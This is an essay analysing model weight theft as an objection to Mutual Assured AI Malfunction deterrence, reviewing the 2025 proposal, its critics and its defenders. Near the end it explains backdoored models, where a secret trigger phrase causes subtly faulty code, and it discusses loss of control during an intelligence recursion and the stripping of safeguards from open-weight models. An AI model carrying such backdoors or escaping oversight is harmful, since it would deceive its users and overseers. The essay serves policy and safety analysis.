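# Model weight theft as an objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

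## What the 2025 proposal says about sabotage and stolen weights

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence among great powers, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through advanced AI must expect them to sabotage its project. One objection is that a trained AI model is a file, so anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it even if the datacenter that trained it is later sabotaged. On this view, preventing theft depends on security rather than threats of sabotage.

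Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt once ran Google; Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper is about how states should behave as superintelligence comes within reach. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics soon brought up weight theft. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney gave it as one reason to doubt that the first state to build a superintelligence would dominate the rest. Hendrycks and his coauthors had already written about stolen weights in more than one place, and had raised more than one concern about them.

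### Why a copy works without the original

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths are the model's weights. During training, the developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong so that later outputs improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, the stage of training that needs the most computing takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, which uses fewer chips and more labour, then adapts the model to particular uses.

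To run a finished model, a process called inference, a computer loads the weights, takes in a question or a task, and calculates an output. It doesn't need the training data or the machines that did the training, because whatever the model learned is already in the weights. Inference doesn't change the weights either. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, describes the stored version of a model as unchanged across millions of requests. It also says that inference runs on rented chips, in shared datacenters and at sites spread over a wide area, whereas training tends to happen in purpose-built clusters under tighter control. A model in commercial use therefore exists in many places at once, most of which were not used to train it.

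A thief who takes the file of weights avoids months of engineering and the cost of training. *CloakLM* says a competitor serving a stolen model would pay almost nothing beyond the running costs. Those costs matter a good deal, though, to a state that wants power rather than a cheap chatbot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. A thief with few chips would get a slow or scarce version of what the owner has, while one with large datacenters could run many copies and continue training from the point the owner had reached. The thief would not get the owner's training code, data or staff, so the file helps less with building the next model than with using this one.

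Owners cannot recall copied weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this of open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. Hosting sites can take a model down, but people who have stored it keep it. They can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Stolen weights would carry similar risks, and the thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. As of December 2025, no case of weight theft had been confirmed and publicly documented, so the participants in the 2025 dispute were arguing about a danger they expected.

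### From fear of a rival to deterrence

MAIM starts from the effect superintelligence would have on the balance of power between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus mainly on one route to superintelligence, an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AIs design the next generation. A state that starts a recursion and keeps control of it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals, even those with nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and the authors think a recursion at full speed would likely lead to loss of control. A rival therefore has reason to be alarmed in both cases.

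The rival also cannot count on the builder to be careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. The proposal warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. It concludes that superpowers will not passively let a competitor build a large lead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the core of the argument, which is that capable nations would probably threaten to preemptively sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

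Whether such a threat is believable depends on how exposed the project is, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it is very exposed. A frontier training run needs a vast concentration of chips, power and cooling in places that satellites can see. No one can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and make a later tenfold expansion prohibitively difficult. Hackers and insiders could still get at a buried project, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction. The paper also argues that missiles would probably be unnecessary, because training runs are so unpredictable that a covert attack that leaves a model mediocre might pass for bad luck.

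A government that understands all this should expect rivals to disable its bid for dominance before the project nears completion, and so should see little point in starting. That expectation is the deterrent. The authors call MAIM the default regime because, on their account, the exposure and the motive to exploit it already exist, and states only have to recognise the fact. They compare it with the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, on the reasoning that a side which felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, the authors want states to agree not to fortify their datacenters. They also want:

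- datacenters in remote areas, so that an attack would spare cities;
- inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report on compliance without revealing secrets, to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service;
- and, eventually, off-switches under joint control.

The standoff is supposed to buy time for arrangements of this kind. The authors do not expect it to last for decades.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation for an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. MAIM seems to rely mostly on denial, although the proposal also includes threats against assets unrelated to AI. Denial works only while sabotaging the project withholds the capability. That seems a fair assumption during training, because the developer needs chips, electricity and cooling for months. Once the weights exist, they might also be stored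 outside the datacenter, so sabotaging it might not withhold the capability.

### Theft as a rung on the ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project. It calls for each side to know in advance how such attacks might escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited one for the start of a war. Its example of an escalation ladder has five levels.

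| Level, from lowest to highest | Actions on it |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's workplace communications, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; covertly degrading training runs; cyberattacks that make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that serve them; deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on datacenters or power plants |
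| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many datacenters; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

The proposal places "Model weights stolen" on the second level, beside acts that damage the victim's project. Corrupting a training run leaves a rival with a worse model, but copying the weights leaves the rival's model unchanged and gives the thief one too. Theft therefore seems to belong one level down, with espionage. The chapter's discussion of sabotage does not explain the higher placement, since it covers tampering with weights and corrupting them rather than stealing them. One possible reason is that theft and sabotage both shrink the lead that a rival fears, a reading that defenders of MAIM later adopted.

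Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated that one superpower might steal another's model. They listed theft among the moves that states might make against each other, below the threshold of open sabotage, and so treated it as something to expect in a working MAIM regime.

### Intent and capability

Deterrence is the first of the strategy's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. The third, competitiveness, includes domestic chip manufacturing and military use of AI, and has little to do with theft.

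The first part of the strategy is meant for actors that threats can deter, and the second for those that threats may not. Superpowers have much to lose and tend to weigh the consequences of their actions, so the prospect of mutual sabotage can deter them. Rogue actors are less predictable. A group that wants to release a pathogen has no datacenter worth attacking and may not care about retaliation, so the only dependable course is to limit its capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* models this second part on the treaties and controls that keep fissile material and chemical and biological agents out of terrorists' hands, and proposes three lines of defence. Compute security means knowing where AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security protects weights and sensitive research. AI security consists of safeguards that stop people from misusing the models they can access.

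"Superintelligence Strategy" places the protection of weights under nonproliferation, with the stated purpose of keeping potentially catastrophic models from rogue actors. But weight protection also matters for deterrence, because the paper says that MAIM, like mutual assured destruction, requires that destabilizing capabilities stay with rational actors. If such weights leaked to a terrorist group, deterrence would be weaker because no state could remove the group's capability by striking a datacenter, and the group would have no project of its own to lose.

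### Security that stops short of superpowers

In the paper's section on information security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call security against superpowers implausible and aim to stop well-resourced terrorists as well as insiders who might leak a model out of ideological conviction. The Center for AI Safety's short summary of the strategy, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, seems to set a higher standard. It calls for safeguarding weights "like classified intelligence", and governments normally classify information to protect it from foreign intelligence services.

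Other passages in the paper help explain the low expectation. The authors write that a state can spy on most AI companies using only an undisclosed flaw in common office or phone software. They expect intelligence agencies to place insiders in rival projects or extort people who already work there. They also argue against a crash American programme to build superintelligence, and doubt it could stay secure partly because a large fraction of its top researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals. The two halves of the strategy are at least consistent about how porous AI companies are, because the same weaknesses make sabotage easy. A developer that could shut out a superpower's spies altogether would also shut out many of the covert attacks on which MAIM depends.

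*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. This ranking makes sense within the paper's framework. A rival superpower already has nuclear weapons and has lived under deterrence for decades, so one more dangerous capability in its hands is bad but familiar. A public release reaches everyone with enough hardware, including people whom no threat of sabotage would restrain. For the same reason, the paper rejects what it calls the hands-off strategy, whose supporters want advanced American weights to keep being released openly.

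This comparison matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. With a gap that small, a capability that a company guards closely today may be free to download within a year, without any theft. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists would then have reason to spend at least as much effort on decisions about release as on preventing theft. The ranking is less comforting to someone who worries mainly about a contest between the United States and China, since it barely addresses how a stolen superintelligence would affect that contest.

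In a chart of strategic options, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends the middle level of security, with several "responsible states" holding the weights, which fits its opposition to a monopoly by any one country. A superpower that stole its rival's model would create a similar distribution without anyone's agreement, which may be part of why the paper is fairly calm about such a theft. But each additional state that holds the weights is another place from which terrorists or a disaffected employee could steal them. Moderate security would have to work in all of those states at once, because a leak from the least careful one would undo the others' efforts.

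## The objection in the 2025 critiques

Several 2025 critiques of MAIM made parts of the objection from theft, but none of those discussed here made all of it. Barnett and Scher (2025) came closest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

### The argument in steps

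Oscar Delaney later restated MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The objection from theft can take a similar form. When the thief is a rival superpower, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. MAIM keeps a dangerous AI capability out of a state's hands by threatening to disable the project that would produce it.
2. A finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without repeating the training.
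3. A rival superpower can steal a copy.
4. Disabling the datacenter that trained the model destroys neither the stolen copy nor the thief's chips.
5. Therefore, once the model exists, sabotaging its developer does not keep it from the thief. Someone has to prevent the theft.

When the weights leak to the public, the argument changes:

1. MAIM deters an actor by threatening its AI project.
2. A finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without repeating the training.
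3. An insider, a thief or a careless government can put the file on the internet.
4. Some of the people who download it have no AI project to lose.
5. Therefore threats of sabotage do not keep a leaked model from those people. Someone has to prevent the leak.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would accept most of the leak version, since they already rely on nonproliferation rather than MAIM to deal with terrorists. It damages MAIM mainly if leaks are hard to prevent, because the strategy would then offer little against rogue actors. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter commented that nonproliferation cannot be the main approach, because models are so useful and so easy to distribute, and argued for stronger defences against biological attack. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defences because they expect some technologies, including biological weapons, to heavily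 favour the attacker.

The rival version depends more on timing. If deterrence works as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) intend, nobody finishes a superintelligence, so there is none to steal. The argument therefore applies mostly when deterrence has already partly failed, perhaps because the rival misread the signs or did not dare to strike. It also applies to models that nobody thought worth sabotaging. Companies regularly finish commercial models, and a thief could build something more dangerous from one.

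The rival version could use threats as well as better security to prevent theft, even if it could not use threats to sabotage datacenters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for the United States to commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. It proposes a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement to influence adversaries. This would be deterrence by punishment, and it would require the United States to identify the thief.

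### A file and a datacenter

DeepSeek-R1, for example, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At about one byte each, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in about an hour and a half.

Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, because the weights must fit in the memory of the AI chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working data. A closed model ten times as large would need about seven terabytes of storage and perhaps ten such servers. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and Hendrycks and Khoja say the hardware for frontier development costs billions of dollars.

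The effect of a strike therefore depends on when it comes. Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 100 days on 50,000 chips, which is 5 million chip-days of work. It regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, at another location. A rival then destroys the training site, and the developer has to continue at a smaller one with 5,000 chips of the same kind.

| Strike comes | Training left to do | Time to finish at the smaller site |
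|---|---|---|
| On day 20 | 4 million chip-days | 800 days |
| On day 80 | 1 million chip-days | 200 days |
| After day 100 | None | None |

The figures are invented and the arithmetic ignores the difficulty of moving a training run, but the pattern should hold generally. An early strike delays the developer by years and a late one by months, while a strike after training ends destroys only the site. The delays are the same for a thief who has stolen the latest checkpoint and owns a cluster of 5,000 chips. A strike therefore cannot take back a finished model, and it might not even reach all the developer's own copies. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk about protecting datacenters and weights, mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

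The line between unfinished and finished models is also less clear than it appears in the table. A checkpoint from day 80 is already a working model, though a weaker one. A finished model can become more capable through further training or software that lets it carry out longer tasks. Barnett and Scher note that if a dangerous capability needs only a little extra training of an existing model, other countries may get no early warning of it. A thief with a modest cluster could do that training in secret.

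However, the example supports the rival version of the objection less well than the leak version. One server can run one instance of the model or serve a modest number of users, which may be enough for a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen. A state that wants an intelligence recursion would need thousands of AIs working at once, and so a great many servers. Those would sit in large datacenters, which other states could find and attack. Stealing the model would spare the state the cost of training, but it could still lose its datacenters.

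### Sabotage as delay

The earliest critics of MAIM also considered copies of models, but mostly those kept by the developer. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assumed that developers keep backups, and doubted that limited sabotage could stop a large training run indefinitely. He was not sure it would cause even a few months' delay, or that such a delay would be worth much. He also accepted that nonproliferation means securing the weights of frontier models, but his review did not discuss what happens to deterrence if someone steals them anyway.

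David Abecassis developed the point about delay in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published on 11 April. He checked MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the state making the threat can credibly carry it out. For MAIM, carrying it out means stopping the project. Abecassis thought sabotage would usually only slow it down:

- **Tampering with training.** Developers track a model's performance closely while they train it, so they would probably notice the damage well before the end. They could then restart, or return to the last good version.
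- **Malware that breaks hardware.** The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Abecassis estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may differ in design and belong to different operators, and a developer that noticed an attack could simply cut the power.
- **Missiles and drones.** These also have trouble reaching enough of the hardware, and an open attack risks a wider conflict.

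Abecassis also cited tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis between the United States and China. Both sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admitted that the sample was small. The outcomes also depend on what the designers and players believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of what real attacks would do.

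In a talk the following month, Thiergart gave a reason to take delay more seriously. Once AI systems do most AI research, and each advance speeds up the next, a country that lost days, weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up. If so, a temporary delay could be enough to let the other side get there first, or to keep the two sides level long enough for them to negotiate. Abecassis and Thiergart seem to disagree less about how much damage sabotage does than about how much a few months matter, which depends on how fast AI would be improving at the time.

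MIRI's essay doesn't mention stolen weights, but its argument easily extends to them. A developer that returns to a checkpoint still needs chips and time to finish training, whereas a thief with a finished model has no training left to do. Theft would therefore be a harder problem for denial than backups are, at least where the thief already has enough chips to use the model.

Abecassis's remedy would also affect the risk of theft, though he may not have intended it to. He wanted states to draw their red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, so that nobody develops the most advanced AI. If that worked, there would be no superintelligence to steal. But the capable models that already exist could still be stolen, and the world would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI for as long as the restrictions lasted.

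### Theft as a reason to expect no monopoly

Wildeford and Delaney wrote about stolen weights. Part of their article's comparison with nuclear deterrence draws on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary that the research organisation RAND published on 13 March 2025. The article came out after that commentary and before 22 September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply to MAIM's critics.

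Wildeford and Delaney say that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though large advances in AI-enabled hacking or defence could change this. Theft might then keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind, so they count it among their reasons to doubt that one state would dominate. Their other reasons are that progress may be too gradual for any country to get far ahead, and that a country's nuclear weapons may survive even against a rival with better AI.

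This objection is nearly the opposite of the one above. If theft keeps the superpowers roughly level, neither has much reason to sabotage the other, and MAIM is less necessary. Under the earlier objection, MAIM is less effective because sabotage comes too late to keep the capability from a thief. Both could be true. If China stole an American superintelligence, neither state would have a monopoly, but both would be running a system that they might be unable to control. That could reassure someone who worries mainly about dominance, but not someone who worries mainly about loss of control.

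After making the point about theft, Wildeford and Delaney assume for the sake of argument that AI would lead to world domination if nobody intervened, and ask whether sabotage could prevent that. They argue that a state can rebuild a destroyed datacenter or move its training elsewhere, and that training may come to depend less on any one site. They do not connect these doubts about strikes to their earlier premise that China can steal the weights, or mention that a stolen copy would survive the strike.

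Their argument from theft is also incomplete, because a stolen file matches the owner's model only on the day of the theft. If the owner is improving its models quickly, a thief has to steal repeatedly to keep up, or have enough chips and researchers to continue the work alone. Wildeford and Delaney estimated at the time that the United States was about six months ahead. With a lead of that size, a single theft might close the gap for a while, but during an intelligence recursion the copy could be out of date within weeks.

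### Watching a project and stealing from it

MAIM works only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing, because otherwise neither can tell when to strike. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher described a world held in check by threats of sabotage, where the main AI projects must be secure enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to spy on them and sabotage them. They were unsure whether real projects would have that level of security.

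Barnett and Scher also explain why existing models would be a problem for such a regime. Its success depends on what they call breakout time, which is how long a country would need to move secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond within that time. If a country already has AI systems that can automate AI research, breakout could be very quick even with limited computing power. They conclude that countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and that proving they had done so looks difficult. Stolen weights would raise the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because the thief would probably not have admitted to having them.

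This brings them close to the rival version. They also say that, without government help on security, states would probably steal frontier weights and erase much of the American lead. But they predict this for a future in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and don't apply it to the one with sabotage threats. There they rate the risk of misuse as low, which seems to assume that nobody who would misuse the weights gets them. They also don't mention that a strike on the developer's datacenter would not affect a copy of the weights in another country.

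Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers on 14 August 2025, approaches the same difficulty through espionage, though most of the article is about how hard it is to judge a rival's progress. Arnold argues that counting chips and datacenters can mislead because better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 had surprised American officials for this reason. A state that wants a fuller picture therefore has to get closer to the research, and spies who can read a laboratory's research plans may also be able to take the research. Arnold sees only a fine line between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets to win the race.

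Arnold writes about secrets in general rather than weights, and his concern is escalation. A government that discovers foreign spies in its leading laboratory may not know whether they came to watch or to steal, and may respond as if they came to steal. But his point also supports the claim that a rival can steal a copy of the weights, and it suggests that MAIM could make theft easier. If deterrence requires states to tolerate some espionage against their AI projects, they may be tolerating the access that a thief needs. Arnold proposes tracking more signs of progress, including algorithms and data, and setting clear thresholds for action. Better knowledge of a rival's algorithms could prevent a mistaken strike, but it would often have to come from inside the laboratory.

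## The replies from MAIM's defenders

The longest reply to MAIM's critics, by Hendrycks and Khoja, does not directly answer the objection from theft. Wildeford and Delaney had given several reasons to doubt that one state would dominate the rest through AI. One was that the United States and China are only months apart, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They did not address another reason, that China could steal an American model. Hendrycks had not addressed it either in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview for Lawfare in the month the MAIM paper came out.

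The paper, the interview and a reader's comment still provide material for four replies: theft is itself a maiming attack; a thief who wants a recursion also needs datacenters, which are exposed to attack; leaks to terrorists are a matter for nonproliferation; and developers can make thieves distrust what they steal.

### Theft as a maiming attack

The first reply came from a reader who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article. The reader argued that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI capabilities and its rival's, not on how capable either side's AI is. Stealing weights narrows that gap, so the reader called it "arguably a type of maiming attack". The MAIM paper's escalation ladder also lists theft under covert sabotage, though without giving this reason.

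If the reader is right, theft is part of how MAIM works. A government planning a bid for dominance would have to expect rivals to either stop the project or copy the result, and either way it would not have a monopoly.

Suppose the leading state is six months ahead of its rival, measured in months of work at the leader's pace, and the rival advances at half that pace. At the start of a six-month period, the rival can steal the leader's best model, halt the leader's project for the whole period, do both, or do neither.

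| Rival's action | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months | 3 months | Leader 9 months ahead |
| Halt only | None | 3 months | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Theft only | 6 months | 6 from the theft, 3 from its own work | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Theft and halt | None | 6 from the theft, 3 from its own work | Rival 3 months ahead |

With these invented numbers, theft and sabotage help the rival equally, which supports the reader's comment. They are equal only because the halt lasts exactly as long as the original lead. A theft erases the leader's entire lead at that time, while a halt gains the rival only as many months as it lasts. Against a leader eighteen months ahead, a theft would therefore gain the rival three times as much as a six-month halt. Abecassis also doubted that sabotage could cause a full halt.

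The last row is harder to reconcile with the reply. Theft alone can equalise a lead, but if the thief also sabotages the leader, it can overtake the leader and make its own bid for dominance. A leader that discovers a theft can't tell whether sabotage will follow, and might reasonably respond as if it will. This makes theft more dangerous than its place near the bottom of the ladder suggests.

The gap also reopens after a theft alone. A thief moving at half the leader's pace would fall half a month further behind every month, so it would have to steal a new model every four months to stay within two months of the leader. Its real pace would depend on its chips and on what else it stole. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks an attacker would learn little about how to do AI research from the weights alone. But an intruder who has spent months inside a company's network might well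 take the techniques behind AI progress too. A RAND report on protecting these techniques describes them as spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and therefore much harder to contain than weights.

In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a researcher on weight security, gave a higher estimate of the value of theft. Nevo thought that stealing models might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This is compatible with the example, because a state that is far behind could gain those years and still trail the leader.

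Months are also a poor measure of a lead once progress speeds up, as the reader who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article recognised. Suppose some measure of capability normally doubles every year but doubles every month during a recursion. A model with a three-month lead would be about 1.2 times as capable as its rival in normal conditions, but eight times as capable during the recursion. A thief that stole a model in the first week of a recursion might be hopelessly behind by the third month, unless it used the model to start its own recursion.

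Theft also does nothing about loss of control, since it leaves the first recursion running and may start a second.

### The thief's own datacenters

The second reply is that a thief who starts a recursion becomes a target like any other state. In the interview, Hendrycks described a possible recursion in which a company with about 200 researchers could instead run 100,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. That would take an enormous amount of computing, in datacenters so large that they would be hard to hide.

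The best reply to the rival version of the objection is that MAIM doesn't limit the threat to the datacenter that trained the model. Disabling that datacenter leaves the thief's chips untouched, but if the thief's rivals can see where it runs the recursion and reach the site, they can deter the thief as they would have deterred the original developer.

Abecassis had argued that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that if intervening during the recursion proves too late, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier limits. Earlier limits on training would come too late to stop a thief, however, because someone else has already trained the stolen model.

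A thief's recursion may be harder to detect than the original project. MIRI's essay notes that proposals of this kind assume other states can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level. A state that builds its own frontier model has to do a long training run, which other states can watch for. A thief skips that stage, and a large country could run the recursion in datacenters that already serve ordinary customers, which would look the same in satellite images. In the defenders' favour, a developer that notices the theft knows exactly how capable the stolen model is, and it usually knows less about a model that a rival built itself.

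The target would also be riskier to attack. Delaney points out in the IAPS review that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. This risk seems greater for a datacenter that recently ran software for hospitals and banks, and may still do so, than for a remote site built for one training run.

Some dangerous uses of a stolen model also don't involve a recursion. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the capabilities that might give states a reason for sabotage include making the oceans more transparent to find an enemy's nuclear submarines, locating mobile missile launchers, and achieving breakthroughs in missile defence. Each would weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a finished model already had such skills, a state that stole it might be able to use them on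 far fewer chips than a recursion needs, and on machines its military already owns.

The reply may also weaken with time. A reader commenting on Delaney's IAPS review assumed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. On that assumption, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $4 million five years later, and a state could do it at a secret site. The reader thought China might then give up on sabotage, speed up its own project and count on theft to stay close behind. The arithmetic is right if the trend holds, but a small secret project pursuing recursive self-improvement would still have to compete with much larger ones run openly. Such a project is more worrying for someone who fears loss of control than for someone who fears dominance.

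One response is to aim the threat at computing power in general. In the essay *AI 2040*, a critic describes a plan that would make all use of AI computing visible to governments and leave the United States and China each able to destroy the other's computing power, but only by losing its own. This threat would cover both thieves and developers, because both need chips. It would also require the two countries to be far more open with each other than they are now, including about datacenters that have never trained a frontier model.

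### Leaks and nonproliferation

The third reply is that nonproliferation has to address the danger of a terrorist with a leaked model, because threats of sabotage will not. The paper separates deterrence from nonproliferation in this way from the start. In the interview, Hendrycks explained why the division might hold in practice. An AI with expert virology skills is very dangerous in a rogue actor's hands but of less interest to a superpower, which already has nuclear weapons. Superpowers therefore have little reason to sabotage each other over it and good reason to cooperate in keeping it from everyone else, as they did with the treaty banning biological weapons.

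Frazier, the interviewer, asked whether China might let militants have advanced AI to draw the United States into a war in the Middle East. Hendrycks thought this unlikely because advanced capabilities are so intertwined that it would be difficult to pass on some without the rest. His argument gives governments a reason not to leak a model on purpose, but it doesn't address leaks caused by a government's carelessness or by an employee with a grievance.

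The reply is a fair statement of what MAIM is for, but it leaves no defence if nonproliferation fails. Once the weights are public, hardware is the main thing left to control. Hendrycks put the price of an AI chip at $30,000 or more, so the eight chips in a server that can hold a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would cost at least $240,000. Officials can look for tens of thousands of chips if they want warning of a recursion, but to keep a leaked model out of use they have to worry about single servers, including those that companies have already sold or that anyone can rent.

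The passage of time reduces the danger from a leak much less than the danger from theft by a rival state. In the example above, a stolen model becomes less valuable to a competing power as the leader moves ahead. Nevo, in the 80,000 Hours interview, was most concerned about someone using a model to do something terrible, and pointed out that a model capable of this stays capable of it after the company has built a better one. A two-year-old model that can help design a pathogen is still dangerous, even if it is outdated as a product, at least until there are good defences against what it can do.

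This reply is also in some tension with the claim that theft is a kind of maiming attack. If superpowers come to regard stealing each other's models as normal, each theft leaves one more government with weights to protect. The superpowers would also have to work together to keep weights from terrorists while trying to steal them from each other. They could probably share intelligence about smugglers and terrorist groups. Sharing good methods for protecting weights would be harder, since each country would be helping the other block its own spies.

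### Backdoors that a thief has to worry about

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers declare backdoors in their weights, so that a thief cannot trust a stolen model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret input, called a trigger, sets off. For instance, a developer could train a model to write good code in general but add subtle errors whenever a certain phrase appears. A thief who tested the model without knowing the phrase would find nothing wrong.

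A backdoor is deterrence by denial applied to the theft itself, since it makes the stolen file less useful. It also takes little effort, because a developer might get much of the benefit by falsely claiming to have planted one. Others would find it difficult to prove that the model has no backdoor. Delaney's review applies the same idea to China, which might plant malicious code in American training runs or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models with sensitive military work.

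A declared backdoor may do less to prevent a recursion than to prevent military use. A general would be foolish to give a suspect model control of weapons, because the first sign of a backdoor could be a lost battle. But a recursion consists largely of research, and people can often check research results. They can run the code on an isolated machine and measure whether a new training method produces a better model. These checks would slow the thief down, and subtle sabotage might get past them. A declared backdoor would do even less against a terrorist group, which may be content with a model that helps most of the time.

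The developer also has to keep the trigger secret. In the interview, Hendrycks called American AI "basically an open book" to China, and a spy who can read a company's messages might learn the trigger, or learn that there isn't one. But the trigger should be much easier to protect than the weights, because it can be a single phrase known to three people, while the weights have to be stored on thousands of machines. If the trigger leaked, the damage would go beyond the stolen copy, since a rival could use the phrase against the models the owner relies on.

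The idea therefore looks useful for making theft less rewarding, but too uncertain to replace preventing it, because a thief may decide that a model with a possible backdoor is still much better than its own.

### When theft makes sabotage unnecessary

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer the objection, but two remarks in their essay bear on it. They call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and give this as one reason why states can sabotage frontier projects, but they do not mention that it would also let a state steal the finished model. They also say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or of stealing their best models.

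In this second remark, theft helps keep the peace, because a government that expects to get a copy can wait, whereas it might otherwise feel it has to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use this to argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They do not consider the case in which a state is right to expect a copy and so has little reason to threaten sabotage.

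Delaney considered that case in December 2025, in the review for IAPS, a think tank. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM will slow American AI development by at least six months. This comes from multiplying a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then carries out attacks that cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

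Delaney gives theft as one reason to doubt the middle step. If China can still steal unsecured weights deep into an intelligence explosion, the United States may never have a large lead, and so there may be no need for preemptive attacks. Even without theft, China could follow closely behind if AI progress were slow enough. Theft would also be relevant to the first estimate, which is about a world where no other country has AI as advanced as America's. If China were confident that it could steal each new model, it would not expect that situation to arise.

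A defender of MAIM who wants to prevent a monopoly can accept theft as a substitute for sabotage. That outcome is worse for one who wants to slow everyone down, because a state that depends on stealing the leader's models has a reason to let the leader keep making them.

A state that chose to steal weights could still resort to sabotage. The reader who wrote about falling training costs also pointed out that theft requires cyber operations. Hackers inside a network to copy the weights may also be able to corrupt them. China could therefore start by stealing and switch to sabotage if it could no longer get copies, without having to gain access from scratch.

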